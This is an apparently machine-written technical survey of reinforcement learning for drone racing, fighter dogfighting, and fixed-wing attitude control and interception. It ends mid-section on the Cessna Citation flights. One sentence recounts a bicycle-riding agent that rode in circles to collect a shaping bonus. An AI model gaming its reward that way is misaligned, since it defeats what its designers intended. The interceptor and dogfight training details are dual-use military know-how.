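# Reinforcement learning for unmanned combat vehicles and UAV flight control: what has been shown and how robust it is

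## How a vehicle controller is trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a type of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. Researchers have used it to train controllers for small unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs), simulated and real fighter aircraft, and off-road unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs). Training produces a policy, which is a function, usually a neural network, that turns what the vehicle senses into a command many times a second. Almost all training happens in a simulator because an untrained policy crashes constantly. The finished policy then has to work on a real vehicle, whose physics the simulator only approximates.

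The established alternative to RL is a classical controller, which engineers design from equations and tune by hand. In *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Lee (2026) explains that optimal control derives a feedback law from a mathematical model and an objective, while RL learns a strategy through interaction and experience. The two approaches share most of their mathematics, and many real vehicles combine them.

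### Observation, action, reward

At each time step in training, the policy receives an observation and outputs an action. The simulator then advances the physics by a fraction of a second and returns a new observation and a reward. A crash or a time limit ends the episode, and another begins.

A racing drone from Delft University of Technology makes a compact example. Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, gave their policy twenty numbers: the drone's position and velocity relative to the next gate, its tilt, its turn rates, the speed of each propeller, and the location and direction of the gate after that. The policy returned four numbers, one command per motor. The network in between had three layers of 64 units, roughly ten thousand adjustable values, which is small enough to run a thousand times a second on the drone's own microcontroller. Their reward function,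 the formula that scores each step, was short:

reward = (distance to the gate one step ago − distance now) − 0.001 × (size of the turn rate)

A collision replaced this reward with −10. The formula doesn't describe a racing line or how to bank into a turn. Training ran for 100 million steps, with 100 simulated drones flying in parallel. At the simulator's 100 steps a second, that is about eleven and a half days of continuous flying. The training algorithm made actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected, and less likely otherwise.

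The reward for a single step is a poor guide on its own. Slowing before a gate costs progress now and may prevent a crash a second later. RL algorithms therefore maximize the expected sum of all future rewards, with later ones weighted less:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + γ³ r₃ + … ]

Here π is the policy, rₜ is the reward at step t, and E is an average over everything random (starting positions, sensor noise and the policy's own choices). The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. By a common rule of thumb, which *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) applies to the control of detonation engines, the effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ) steps. At 50 decisions a second, a factor of 0.99 gives a horizon of 100 steps, or two seconds, and a factor of 0.999 gives 1,000 steps, or twenty seconds. Rewards lose value gradually with delay, with no cut-off at the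 horizon. At the same decision rate, a reward ten seconds away keeps less than 1% of its value with a factor of 0.99 and about 61% with a factor of 0.999.

A change in the third decimal place of the discount factor can therefore alter which kind of behaviour earns the most reward. van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026), in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, trained a small aeroplane to intercept other drones, and raised the factor from 0.99 to 0.999 to encourage longer-term path planning. The decision rate matters as much as the factor. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent built for a simulated F-16 dogfighting competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Its manoeuvring policies acted 50 times a second, and another policy chose among them ten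 times a second. Both kinds used a factor of 0.99, which gave the manoeuvring policies a horizon of two seconds and the choosing policy a horizon of ten, in fights that could last five minutes.

### Two algorithms

Most published vehicle controllers are trained with one of two algorithms, PPO or SAC. Both train a second network, the critic, alongside the policy. The critic estimates future reward so that the algorithm can judge an action against what it expected. Only the policy runs on the vehicle, so designers give the critic information that no real vehicle could measure. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza (2022), in *A Benchmark Comparison of Learned Control Policies for Agile Quadrotor Flight*, gave their critic the simulated drone's true deviations in mass and drag but withheld them from the policy.

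*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO). The current policy controls the vehicle in a batch of simulated episodes, and the algorithm then raises the probability of actions that did better than the critic estimated and lowers the probability of the others. Because the batch records only what the old policy did, repeated updates on it can change the policy so much that it behaves in ways the batch has no data on. To discourage this, PPO compares each action's new probability with its old one. Once the ratio has moved outside a narrow band, typically 0.8 to 1.2, in the direction that would improve the training objective, moving it further brings no additional improvement. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result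 1. PPO with this limit averaged 0.82. Without any limit the average was −0.39, worse than random, because training went badly wrong on one of the seven tasks. PPO discards the batch after each round and collects another, so it suits simulators that are fast and inexpensive to run.

Soft actor-critic (SAC), which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) describe in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, stores past experience and learns from it repeatedly. It trains the policy to maximize, over all steps, its reward plus α times its entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its choices over the available actions. If two manoeuvres promise about the same reward, the policy keeps trying both, where a plain reward-maximizer might settle on whichever happened to work first. A poor value of α, called the temperature, can ruin the result, so the 2018 version tunes it automatically during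 training. Reusing experience is especially helpful when simulation is slow, as it was for Pope and colleagues, who used SAC. Their flight simulator was so demanding that a machine with 64 processors could run only 21 copies of it at once, and a single manoeuvring policy took up to a month to reach its best performance.

### Making a hard task learnable

Neither algorithm can learn if the agent never receives a reward. In the AlphaDogfight simulator, an agent scored only when its nose pointed almost exactly at the opponent from within a set range, which a beginner flying at random hardly ever manages. Reward shaping addresses this by adding intermediate rewards. Pope and colleagues took advice from fighter pilots and rewarded their policies for getting behind the opponent and closing in, and penalized them for flying too low. Policies trained with different mixtures of these terms fought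 in visibly different ways. One maneuvered patiently to get behind the opponent, while two others, whose rewards left out the term for relative position, attacked from any side, including head on.

Shaping can thus change the task as well as speed up training. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that the best policy stays the best if every situation is given a score, or "potential", and the bonus for each step is the potential after it minus the potential before it. Any other kind of bonus may make a different policy optimal, unless one assumes more about the task. With a potential-based bonus, a policy that returns to its starting point gains and loses the same amount, so going in circles earns it nothing extra. A program learning to ride a bicycle to a goal was given a bonus without this property, and it rode in circles, collecting the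 bonus on every lap. The Delft drone's progress term is close to the potential-based form, because metres gained and then lost cancel out. Most of the dogfighting terms instead reward the policy at every step for being well placed, so the policies learned the pilots' idea of good flying along with the aim of winning.

A curriculum addresses the same problem by starting with an easy version of the task and making it harder. Van Hamersveld and colleagues trained an interceptor in ten stages. In the first, the target was close, slow and flying straight, so the policy mostly had to learn to stay in the air and head towards it. Later stages added more distant and manoeuvring targets, wind and a camera that lost sight of the target. The policy moved to the next stage when its success rate passed a threshold. Pope and colleagues started their agent against simple scripted aircraft and added harder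 opponents once it was winning more than half its fights.

Some of those harder opponents were earlier versions of the agent itself. In this method, called self-play, the opponents improve as the policy does, so nobody has to program stronger ones. The team also used thirty other opponents and selected difficult ones more often, though none could take up more than 11.7% of the matches. This variety matters because self-play opponents are all versions of the same agent, and a human pilot or a rival's design may fly in ways that none of them did.

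Domain randomization varies the simulator's physical parameters during training. It aims to shrink the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how a policy performs in its simulator and on the vehicle, enough for zero-shot transfer, in which the policy flies the real machine with no further training. The drone in the experiments of Kaufmann and colleagues weighed 0.768 kg, and a policy trained only at that exact mass can come to depend on it. So the program drew a new mass at random from within 30% of the real one at the start of each simulated flight, and did much the same for inertia and drag. The policy was not told the mass, so to score well it had to find commands that worked anywhere between 0.54 and 1.00 kg. Ferede and colleagues randomized nearly every physical parameter in their model, multiplying each by a random factor, and compared ranges of 0, 10, 20 and 30%. At 20%, a motor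 delay of 0.04 seconds could become anything from 0.032 to 0.048. Wider ranges tend to make a policy more tolerant of differences between simulator and vehicle, but slower in flight.

### Four levels of control

A chain of smaller decisions connects a tactical decision to the current in a motor, and a policy can take over at any point along it. In a conventional vehicle, classical controllers handle every step, each receiving commands from the one above.

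| Level | What a policy commands here | What a classical controller does here |
|---|---|---|
| Motors and control surfaces | Thrust of each rotor, or throttle, ailerons, elevator and rudder | Compares measured turn rates with the demanded ones and moves the actuators to remove the difference |
| Attitude and turn rates | How fast to roll, pitch and yaw, and how much total thrust to apply | Works out which tilt and turn rates will produce a demanded acceleration |
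| Guidance along a path | Velocity, heading or the next waypoint | Follows a planned route, or uses a fixed formula to convert the bearing of a waypoint or target into a demanded turn |
| Choice of tactics | Which manoeuvre or mode to use next | Applies rules that experts wrote in advance |

A classical chain of control loops takes time to build. Van Hamersveld and colleagues built a classical autopilot to compare with their learned policy. It had sixteen gains, which set how strongly each loop reacts, and they tuned them by hand, starting with the innermost loops. Their RL policy used one network in place of everything from guidance down to the control surfaces. For the tactical level, *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024) describes classical tools, including finite state machines, which switch between fixed modes when certain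 conditions hold; behaviour trees, which repeatedly run through a hierarchy of checks and actions; and fuzzy rules, in which a condition such as "close" can be partly true.

What a policy commands strongly affects whether it still works when moved to a real vehicle. Kaufmann and colleagues trained three kinds of policy that differed only in whether they commanded single rotors, total thrust with turn rates, or velocities. In a simulator that matched the training conditions, the first two kinds stayed within about 12 centimetres of the set trajectories on average. The velocity policies strayed by up to two metres, because velocity commands do not capture what the vehicle can physically do. In a more accurate simulator with an added delay of 20 milliseconds, the rotor-level policies crashed on the four most demanding trajectories, while the policies that commanded thrust and turn rates completed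 all of them with average errors of 15 centimetres or less.

On the real drone the delay was 60 milliseconds, and the team could not deploy the rotor-level policies at all. The turn-rate policies flew at more than 45 km/h, but they followed the racing trajectory less accurately than a classical model predictive controller, which repeatedly plans a short stretch ahead from the vehicle's equations. Their average error was 53 centimetres, compared with 20 for the predictive controller. The learned policies' stable flight also depended partly on a second classical controller, a small fast loop that turned their commands into rotor thrusts. The AlphaDogfight agent similarly relied on a lower-level controller, since its stick and throttle commands went into the F-16's own flight control system. Saying that a neural network flew an aircraft therefore doesn't specify how much of the control it handled.

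### The ladder of evidence

Where a test took place matters as much as what the policy controlled. The published cases fall on a ladder with five rungs:

1. Simulation. Vehicle, surroundings and opponent are all software, often with better information than any real sensor provides. The AlphaDogfight simulator handed each agent its opponent's position and velocity with no sensor noise.
2. Real vehicle with simulated sensing or targets. The air and the motors are real, but a computer or outside instruments supply some of what the policy reacts to.
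3. Real vehicle with a safety pilot, a human aboard or on the ground who can take control from the policy at once.
4. Unsupervised use. The vehicle does its job with nobody standing by to take over, though it may carry run-time assurance, a simpler system that overrides the controller before it breaks a safety limit.
5. Combat use, against people who are trying to make the vehicle fail.

The interceptor project shows why the second stage of testing exists. After their policy worked in simulation, van Hamersveld and colleagues tried to test the whole system in the air. They found this too difficult, partly because the software for detecting targets in camera images was less reliable than they had hoped. They therefore wrote a script that placed a simulated target at chosen satellite navigation coordinates and computed where it would appear in the image. The real aircraft chased a stationary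 simulated target, then a moving one, and then a second real aircraft. Because the simulated target could not be lost through a detector failure, success against it is good evidence that the policy can control the aircraft, but almost no evidence that the system can detect a real target.

The realism of a test also has to be weighed against the number of trials. Ferede and colleagues ran each policy 1,000 times in simulation, then flew the ones that did well three times each, for twelve seconds a flight. Three real flights can reveal that a policy does not transfer, but they are too few to establish a low failure rate, since a controller that fails half the time will still get through three in a row about once in eight attempts. When a safety pilot takes over, the trial ends before anyone learns what the policy would have done, so the results should include the number of takeovers and the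 reasons for them.

### When "AI" means something else

Much military autonomy involves no RL. Pope and colleagues wrote that the autopilots and terrain-avoidance systems then in service used only deterministic, rule-based methods, which they attributed to a lack of trust in AI. Entries to the AlphaDogfight Trials ranged from rule-based programs to fully learned ones. Gorton and colleagues also cover machine learning methods other than RL, such as imitation learning, in which a program copies recorded demonstrations, and evolutionary algorithms, which search by varying and selecting candidate solutions. Some drones in current wars have little autonomy in the final approach, when people still steer most interceptors by hand, according to van Hamersveld and colleagues.

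In their own project, a neural network picks out the target in the camera image. The team tested this perception system in simulation with three controllers, the RL policy and two classical guidance laws. A manufacturer could sell any of the three combinations as an AI interceptor, although only one uses RL to fly the vehicle. A news report or company announcement that a vehicle "uses AI" therefore does not establish that its controller was trained by RL. A description of the reward function or the training simulator would be good evidence, as would the name of the algorithm. If an announcement includes none of these, the training method is unknown.

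## Quadrotors: stabilization, aerobatics and racing against human champions

A quadrotor steers only by changing the speeds of its four rotors. To move sideways, it must tilt so that part of its thrust points in that direction, then tilt back to stop. Research on learned quadrotor control began with the basic task of holding a position and returning to it after a disturbance. Learned controllers eventually did this about as well as classical ones, though usually on one particular craft. Learning to hover now takes little computing. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained separate policies for 1,000 simulated quadrotors, and most could stay in the air after 100,000 steps, or about three minutes on one core of a laptop.

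Racing took much longer, mainly because a fast-moving drone has to work out where it is from blurred images. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) traces the progress through competitions. The top speed at the first autonomous drone race, in 2016, was 0.6 metres per second (about 2 km/h). By 2019 the winner of AlphaPilot, a million-dollar contest, peaked at 33 km/h, but the best two teams still needed almost twice as long as a professional pilot to finish the course. In the same year, Loquercio and colleagues (2019, *Deep Drone Racing*) trained an image-processing network entirely in simulation, varying the lighting, the backgrounds and the look of the gates. On real tracks it performed about as well as one trained on real images. Some later systems approached expert human speed, but they relied on motion capture, in which cameras fixed around the room measure the drone's position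 almost perfectly, whereas a human pilot has only the view from the drone.

### Swift

Swift, built by Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues at the University of Zurich, was the first autonomous drone to beat human champions using its own sensors (*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, 2023). It competed in first-person-view (FPV) racing, in which human pilots wear goggles that show live video from the drone. The races took place in an airport hangar in June 2022, according to the University of Zurich's *Drone race*.

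Swift estimated its own motion from an onboard stereo camera and an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which senses acceleration and rotation. Such estimates drift, especially at speed, so a neural network also detected the corners of the racing gates in the camera images. Swift could calculate its position from a detected gate because it had a map of the track. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining uncertain measurements, then used that position to correct the drift.

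RL trained only the last part of the system, a small policy network with two layers of 128 units. Its input was 31 numbers: fifteen for position, velocity and orientation, twelve for the corners of the next gate, and four for its own previous command. Its output was a total thrust and three turn rates, the same commands that human pilots give. A conventional flight controller turned these into motor speeds. The reward combined progress towards the next gate, a bonus for keeping that gate in view, a term that favoured smooth commands, and a penalty of 5 for crashing. Training with PPO took 100 million steps, or 50 minutes on a workstation.

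A policy trained only this way performed poorly on the real drone. The team corrected the simulator with about 50 seconds of flight data. They flew the first policy around the real track three times with motion capture supplying its position, and recorded what the onboard sensors would have reported. Comparing the two gave the errors in Swift's sense of where it was. Comparing the real accelerations with the simulated ones gave the errors in the physics. They then added both to the simulator:

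simulated acceleration = physics model + a(state, thrust)

simulated observation = true state + e(state)

The physics errors were mostly the same between runs, so the correction *a* came from the five most similar moments in the recorded data. The sensing errors varied more, so the team modeled *e* with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a range of plausible errors instead of a single value, and drew new samples of drift from it during training. The policy then trained for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator. A second round of data collection and retraining changed the lap time by only about 0.02 seconds.

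Swift's designers modelled the errors of one drone on one track instead of applying domain randomization to the drone's physics. In simulated tests with realistic physics or noisy sensing, Swift completed the course, while a plain RL policy, a policy trained with randomization and a classical planner with model predictive control all failed to finish a lap. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favoured Swift, because only Swift had used real flight data. They gave the other three Swift's model of sensing errors and repeated the noisy-sensing test. All three improved, but only Swift finished reliably.

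The human pilots had a week to practise on the track, which had seven gates and a 75-metre lap. Their drones matched Swift's in weight, shape and propulsion. The first drone to complete three laps won.

| Pilot | Title | Races | Won by Swift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 2019 Drone Racing League world champion | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | Two-time MultiGP World Cup champion | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper | Three-time Swiss champion | 9 | 6 |

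Swift won 15 of 25 races. An evenly matched racer would win at least 15 about one time in five, so the record alone doesn't establish that Swift was better. The timing data are stronger evidence. Swift's fastest race was half a second quicker than the best human one, and over several hundred laps its times were lower on average and varied less. It left the starting podium about 120 milliseconds before the humans and took tighter turns, although the pilots were faster on some parts of the track. Swift's reaction delay was 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots. It could also sense acceleration, which the pilots couldn't feel from the ground. The humans had the better camera, with four times as many frames per second.

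Of Swift's ten losses, four came after it hit a gate, four after it collided with the other drone, and only two because it was slower. Swift had no information about its opponent, so it flew for the fastest expected time whether it was ahead or behind. A human with a clear lead can slow down to avoid the risk of crashing. Human pilots could also recover from a crash and keep racing if the drone still worked, but Swift was not trained to do this. Swift's vision could also fail if the lighting changed.

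### The Abu Dhabi races

Swift raced on the premises of its developers, who needed motion capture to tune it. The Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) removed both advantages at its first drone championship, in April 2025. The organisers gave the autonomous teams identical drones, each with one forward camera and an IMU, and banned outside positioning aids at every stage. The course was two laps through eleven gates with openings 1.5 metres wide. Fourteen teams qualified for the finals week, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's statement *A2RL X DCL Autonomous Drone Championship advances global expertise*.

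The winner was MonoRace, from Delft University of Technology. Its policy has the same compact design as the Delft drone in the previous section and sends motor commands 500 times a second. *From ESA lab to a historic drone race win* (ESA, 2025) traces this AI to the agency's Advanced Concepts Team. The Zurich group could not use its rotor-level policies on a real drone because of delay, but the Delft team kept delays very short by running the network on the flight controller. They also randomized most physical parameters by 40% or more in training.

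MonoRace won the time trial for autonomous drones and then beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. It finished the quarter-final in 17.18 seconds and the semi-final in 16.59. Its human opponents in those heats recorded no times, and neither drone recorded one in the final, so its winning margins can't be measured in seconds. The best human time elsewhere in the tournament was 19.14 seconds, about two and a half seconds slower than MonoRace's semi-final. MonoRace reached 102 km/h on the course. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes another entrant's system, which reached 43 km/h in the time trial and still finished on the podium in several events.

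MonoRace used flight data to improve the drone's estimate of its position, whereas Swift used it to improve the simulator. Without motion capture, the team checked the estimate against the gates, whose size and shape they knew. For each image, a program drew the gates where they should appear if the estimate was correct, and compared them with the gates that the vision network had found. The score was the area of overlap divided by the total area the two covered, so a perfect match scored 1. After a crash or repair had shifted the camera, the program tried different camera angles and kept those with the best score. In one test on real flight data, it started with an error of two degrees in each angle. After 40 tries, the score had risen from 0.64 to 0.78, and the angles were within about one degree of a conventional calibration.

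Bahnam and colleagues trained several policies during the event and found that the faster ones were less reliable. The most reliable policy took about 23 seconds and completed 88% of 43 flights. The policy that won the time trial completed five of its seven flights. Both crashes happened because hard manoeuvres and vibration pushed the accelerometer past its limit of 16 g, which corrupted the position estimate. The team then substituted the acceleration predicted by a model of the drone whenever the sensor hit its limit. All three flights with this correction succeeded, compared with two of four without it. That is too few flights to estimate a failure rate, but the corrected position estimate also matched the drone's real path in the logs of the earlier crashes.

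In simulation, with every physical parameter varied by up to 30%, each policy completed roughly 90% of its 100 runs, in times close to the real ones. The simulated crash rates were a poor guide to real-world safety, because the simulator did not accurately reproduce the errors in camera-based positioning that caused some of the real crashes.

At the second championship, in January 2026, MinChan Kim, an FPV world champion, beat the drone of TII Racing, the team of Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, by five heats to four. The autonomous drones again had one camera and an IMU. TII Racing had set the fastest lap of the event, 12.032 seconds, and the Delft team was second at 12.832, according to the organisers' press release, *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (City AM, 2026). The organisers presented the contest as like for like, although the IMU gives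 the drone information that the pilot doesn't have. They attributed the gains since 2025 to better software but didn't name a training method, so the TII result is evidence about autonomous racing but not necessarily about RL.

Kim's tactics suited an opponent that was fast but could not recover from mistakes. In *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, an account on the institute's own website, Dajani (2026) reports that Kim often let the AI drone lead, flew clean lines behind it and waited for it to crash. In the deciding heat, the AI drone clipped a gate and was out. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the losing team, said the difference between the two was the ability to recover. Al Shehhi also said that unfamiliar lighting could disrupt the camera and that air disturbed by a nearby drone could make the team's drone lose control.

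### Aerobatics

In aerobatics the drone's angle is part of the task, whereas a racing drone can pass through a gate at whatever angle is fastest. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reactive Aerobatic Flight via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy to fly through a series of points, each with a required tilt. The tilt could be fully upside down, and the points could move. Like Swift, the policy commanded thrust and turn rates.

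Its main reward came only when it passed a point, so the team used a curriculum. They began many training flights just short of a point and gradually moved the start further back, using the critic's estimates to pick starts that were neither too easy nor too hard. In simulation this worked better than adding rewards for getting closer, which tended to make it rush toward the next point in a way that spoiled its approach to later ones.

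To prepare the policy for a real drone, the researchers varied air drag by up to 50% either way and the drone's response to commands by up to 20%. They also delayed the commands by making the simulated drone follow the average of the policy's commands over an 80-millisecond window that ended between 4 and 36 milliseconds in the past. This produced an average lag of between 44 and 76 milliseconds.

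On a real quadrotor, with no further training, the policy flew repeatedly through four fixed gates, including stretches of continuous inverted flight. It also looped through a gate moving at about one metre per second, passing through upside down. Motion capture supplied the positions of the drone and the gates, so these flights tested control but not vision. Han and colleagues do not report how many real flights they attempted or how many crashed.

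Their success rates come from simulation. The policy succeeded every time when the points moved at 1.0 metre per second, and 78% of the time at 3.4, well above the training maximum of 2. The real gate moved at the easiest of the speeds tested in simulation. The team also didn't fly a policy trained without the variations in drag and delay, so we can't tell from the experiments how much those variations contributed to the transfer.

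### One network for different quadrotors

Swift's corrections applied to a single drone design, so a different drone would have needed new flight data and retraining. Ferede and colleagues trained one racing policy that flew two quite different drones, with 3-inch and 5-inch propellers, though slightly slower than policies made for each drone. Policies trained in simulation without randomization failed on the real drones.

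A policy with no memory loses speed because it gives the same command for the same observation, whatever drone it is flying. If a weak, heavy drone needs a cautious command to avoid crashing, the policy must give an agile drone the same cautious command. Eschmann and colleagues addressed this by giving their policy a memory. A drone's recent responses to commands contain a good deal of information about its weight and motors, which the policy can use to adjust within a fraction of a second.

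Training had two stages. First, SAC was used to train a separate teacher policy for each of the 1,000 simulated quadrotors. A single student policy then learned to imitate each quadrotor's teacher without being given the quadrotor's physical properties, so it had to infer them from the flight. The student has just 2,084 parameters, about a fifth as many as the Delft racing network. All the training took around 36 hours on one laptop.

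The team flew this student on ten real quadrotors weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms, with different motors, propellers and flight controllers. They also tested it in wind, poked it with a tool in flight and switched it on in mid-air. They reported that it adapted to unfamiliar quadrotors within milliseconds. Nine of the ten had properties inside the range covered in training, and the tenth had a flexible frame that the simulator did not model. The evidence is therefore strongest for new combinations of familiar properties. The policy's task was also easier than racing, since it held positions and followed set paths instead of finding the fastest way round a course.

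### Unknown tracks, interference and opponents

Racing is a demanding test of control because small errors at high speed end in a crash. The best policies flew close to the limits of their motors, and even of their sensors, and outpaced some of the best human pilots on the same course. These results have drawn military interest. In *AI Racing Drone Beats Human Controlled FPV Racing Drones on Aerial Racetrack*, Bunker and Bunker (2026) called the 2025 result an overlooked "AlphaGo moment", a reference to the program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, and said it had implications for future war. The comparison is fair for speed and precision, but a race course lacks much of what makes military flight difficult.

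The drones race on courses known in advance. DeGeurin (2026), in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, contrasts Swift's controlled laboratory with the track in Abu Dhabi, which the Delft team did not control. But the team had a map of the gates and trained policies for that layout during the event. MonoRace's vision also depended on the gates being rectangular.

In September 2026, the AI Grand Prix, a drone competition founded by the American defence company Anduril, had teams race without knowing in advance where the gates would stand. About 3,000 teams entered the virtual qualifying rounds, according to Troha (2026), in *Woodruff School Team Ranks Among Top 10 of AI Drone Competition*. Fifteen reached the semi-final in California, where they flew identical single-camera drones. Brejlová, in the Czech news article *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších*, reports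 that a Kazakh team's drone hit the frame of the first gate at full speed and broke apart. A Czech team's drone found one gate, flew carefully through it and only then looked for the next. That team wrecked two of its four drones but finished ninth and qualified for the final. It is unclear from the article which teams used RL, but the results show how much of the speed in earlier races depended on knowing the course.

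Races also involve no deliberate interference. The closest equivalent in Abu Dhabi was a fault in the 2025 drones, whose camera cables bent under load and picked up electrical noise. This spoiled 8% to 75% of the images on ten recorded flights. MonoRace completed the course with half its images corrupted, because its software discarded gate sightings that disagreed with its predictions. On the worst flight it covered more than 25 metres without a usable image, passed one gate and hit the next. These flights are good evidence of tolerance to random faults, but an adversary would choose when and how to interfere, and could try to create false sightings that agree with the predictions.

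Opponents in these races had no reason to chase or dodge the drone, unlike the targets of the fixed-wing interceptor, but flying alongside them was still difficult. MonoRace could not detect other drones, and in the four-drone race of 2025 it flew into a slower one and came third. In a four-drone race at the 2026 event, two drones clipped gates almost immediately, a third spiralled off course, and only one finished.

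## Small fixed-wing aircraft: holding attitude and intercepting another drone

A fixed-wing aircraft must keep moving forward because its lift comes from air flowing over its wings, so it can't slow to a hover as a quadrotor can when it loses track of a gate. It must also keep a suitable angle of attack, the angle between its wings and the oncoming air. Increasing this angle increases lift up to a limit. Beyond that limit, the air no longer follows the wing's surface, lift drops sharply and the aircraft stalls.

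The controls also affect one another. An aircraft banks to turn, which points part of its lift sideways. Less lift remains to hold it up, so the nose has to rise, which increases the angle of attack and slows the aircraft. A policy that learns to turn hard without learning to manage these effects will lose height or stall.

Stalling was one of the main difficulties when van Hamersveld and colleagues trained their interceptor. An aircraft needs some angle of attack to fly, so they couldn't penalize all of it. At first their simulator ended an episode whenever the angle passed a threshold, but many episodes ended this way without the policy learning to avoid it. They then added a penalty that started at a warning angle, and the policy learned to stay well clear of a stall. They did not model flight after a stall, so the policy could not learn to recover from one.

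Wind affects small aircraft more than large ones because small aircraft fly more slowly. Bøhn, Coates and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs*, flew a small aircraft on a day when the mean wind speed was about 12.5 metres per second, 70% of the aircraft's cruising speed.

The aerodynamic forces are also hard to measure, which makes it hard to build an accurate simulator. Van Hamersveld and colleagues estimated them from three flights. They used the autopilot's estimate of the angle of attack in the first flight and measured it with a wind vane in the other two. Their estimate of how strongly lift rises with angle of attack was less than half as large for the first flight as for either of the others. The model fitted the sideways force poorly in all three. Bøhn and colleagues used wind-tunnel measurements and computer simulations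 of the airflow, but their model still mispredicted the forces that pitch the nose up and down.

### Holding a demanded attitude

In attitude control, the lowest level of flight control, the policy moves the control surfaces to reach the roll and pitch angles set by a pilot or guidance system. Most RL research on it used quadrotors, usually only in simulation. Bøhn and colleagues found only three earlier studies with experiments on real fixed-wing aircraft. Two dealt with a perched landing, and the third controlled only the pitch of an aircraft fixed in a wind tunnel.

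Their own aircraft was a 3.8 kg flying wing with one movable surface on each side. They trained the policy with SAC in a simulator and gave it a short history of recent measurements, from which it could infer how the aircraft was responding. A version without the history never learned to hold the target attitude consistently. The policy was rewarded when roll and pitch were within three degrees of their targets, and slightly more when the angles were changing slowly.

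The method needed little training. Training levelled off after about 40,000 steps, equal to 13 minutes of flight, whereas the racing drones trained for 100 million steps. A policy trained for only 10,000 steps, or just over three minutes, could already fly the real aircraft stably, but it could not follow the most aggressive manoeuvres. Bøhn and colleagues describe this as three minutes of "flight data", but the flying was simulated. The simulator depended on wind-tunnel work and corrections from earlier test flights, so the result also relied on real data not counted in the three minutes.

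In early test flights, the aircraft oscillated so much, especially in pitch, that the team had to halve the policy's commands to keep it in the air. These oscillations had not appeared in simulation. The team first suspected that the simulator exaggerated the aircraft's natural damping, but cutting the simulated pitch damping to a tenth helped only somewhat. When they added a delay between command and response in the simulator, similar oscillations appeared. A policy trained with a delay of 100 milliseconds flew almost without oscillation, although the team had estimated the real delay at only about 10 milliseconds. The large delay probably helped by making the policy more cautious in general, so its success does not show that delay was the whole cause.

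The main tests took place over two days in Norway in September 2021. A pilot handled take-off and landing and could take control at any time. The policy followed a pilot's commands, flew a square of waypoints set by a conventional guidance system, and performed a fixed series of step changes in roll and pitch. The team compared its performance on the step changes with that of ArduPlane, an open-source autopilot that uses a PID controller. A PID controller corrects an error based on its current size, its accumulation over time and its rate of change.

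The learned policy and the PID controller responded to new demands about equally well. The learned policy's commands were slightly rougher in the roll test and 44% rougher in the pitch test, by a measure that combines the size and frequency of the movements. The learned policy also settled at a small constant offset from the demanded angle, while the PID controller did not. The team tried several changes to the training, but none removed this error completely. It was easy to correct outside the policy by measuring the offset and shifting the demand to match, and in waypoint flight the guidance system compensated for it.

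After the PID flights, the aircraft suffered structural damage while the policy was not in control, and the team repaired it with a new wing and duct tape before the RL flights. Bøhn and colleagues take the result as a sign of robustness, since the policy flew an altered aircraft in strong gusts. But because the aircraft had changed, small differences between the two controllers' results can't be attributed to the controllers alone.

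The team changed one input at a time and recorded how the policy's commands changed. Overall, the policy reacted about as strongly as the PID controller, but it had not learned to move the control surfaces less at higher speed, when they have more effect. ArduPlane makes this adjustment by design. The learned policy thus roughly matched an existing controller. Its potential advantage would be in tasks that a PID controller handles badly, such as landing in a deliberate deep stall, which the team left for future work.

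### Learning in flight on a Cessna Citation

Bøhn and colleagues suggested that a method that needs so little data might one day learn entirely on a real aircraft. A team from the German Aerospace Center and Delft University of Technology has done that with a different algorithm and a much larger aircraft, a Cessna Citation II business jet. *Flight Testing Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws* (Konatala, Milz and colleagues, 2024) describes the flights as the world's first demonstration of online RL control on an aircraft of this certification class.

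Their motive was safety. A controller designed for the intact aircraft may use the wrong model after damage or a fault, and one that learns in flight could in principle adapt. Decades of research on this idea have had mixed results. According to *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026), NASA flew adaptive neural networks between 2006 and 2008 and saw unpredictable control behaviour in unexpected flight and fault conditions.

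Most recent work on larger aircraft has been done in simulators. *Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault Tolerant Flight Control* (2022) describes a neural-network policy for a simulated Citation with ideal sensors. In *Perfecting Aircraft Maneuvers with Reinforcement Learning*, Cilan, Demir and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to fly loops and rolls in a simulated jet trainer. Konatala and colleagues chose a simpler method for flight, partly because it had fewer parameters and people could interpret them.

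Their controller has no neural network and no training before take-off. For the first 20 to 25 seconds of a trial, a preset pattern of control movements disturbs the aircraft, and the program fits a local model to the response:

next change in motion ≈ F × (latest change in motion) + G × (change in control surfaces)

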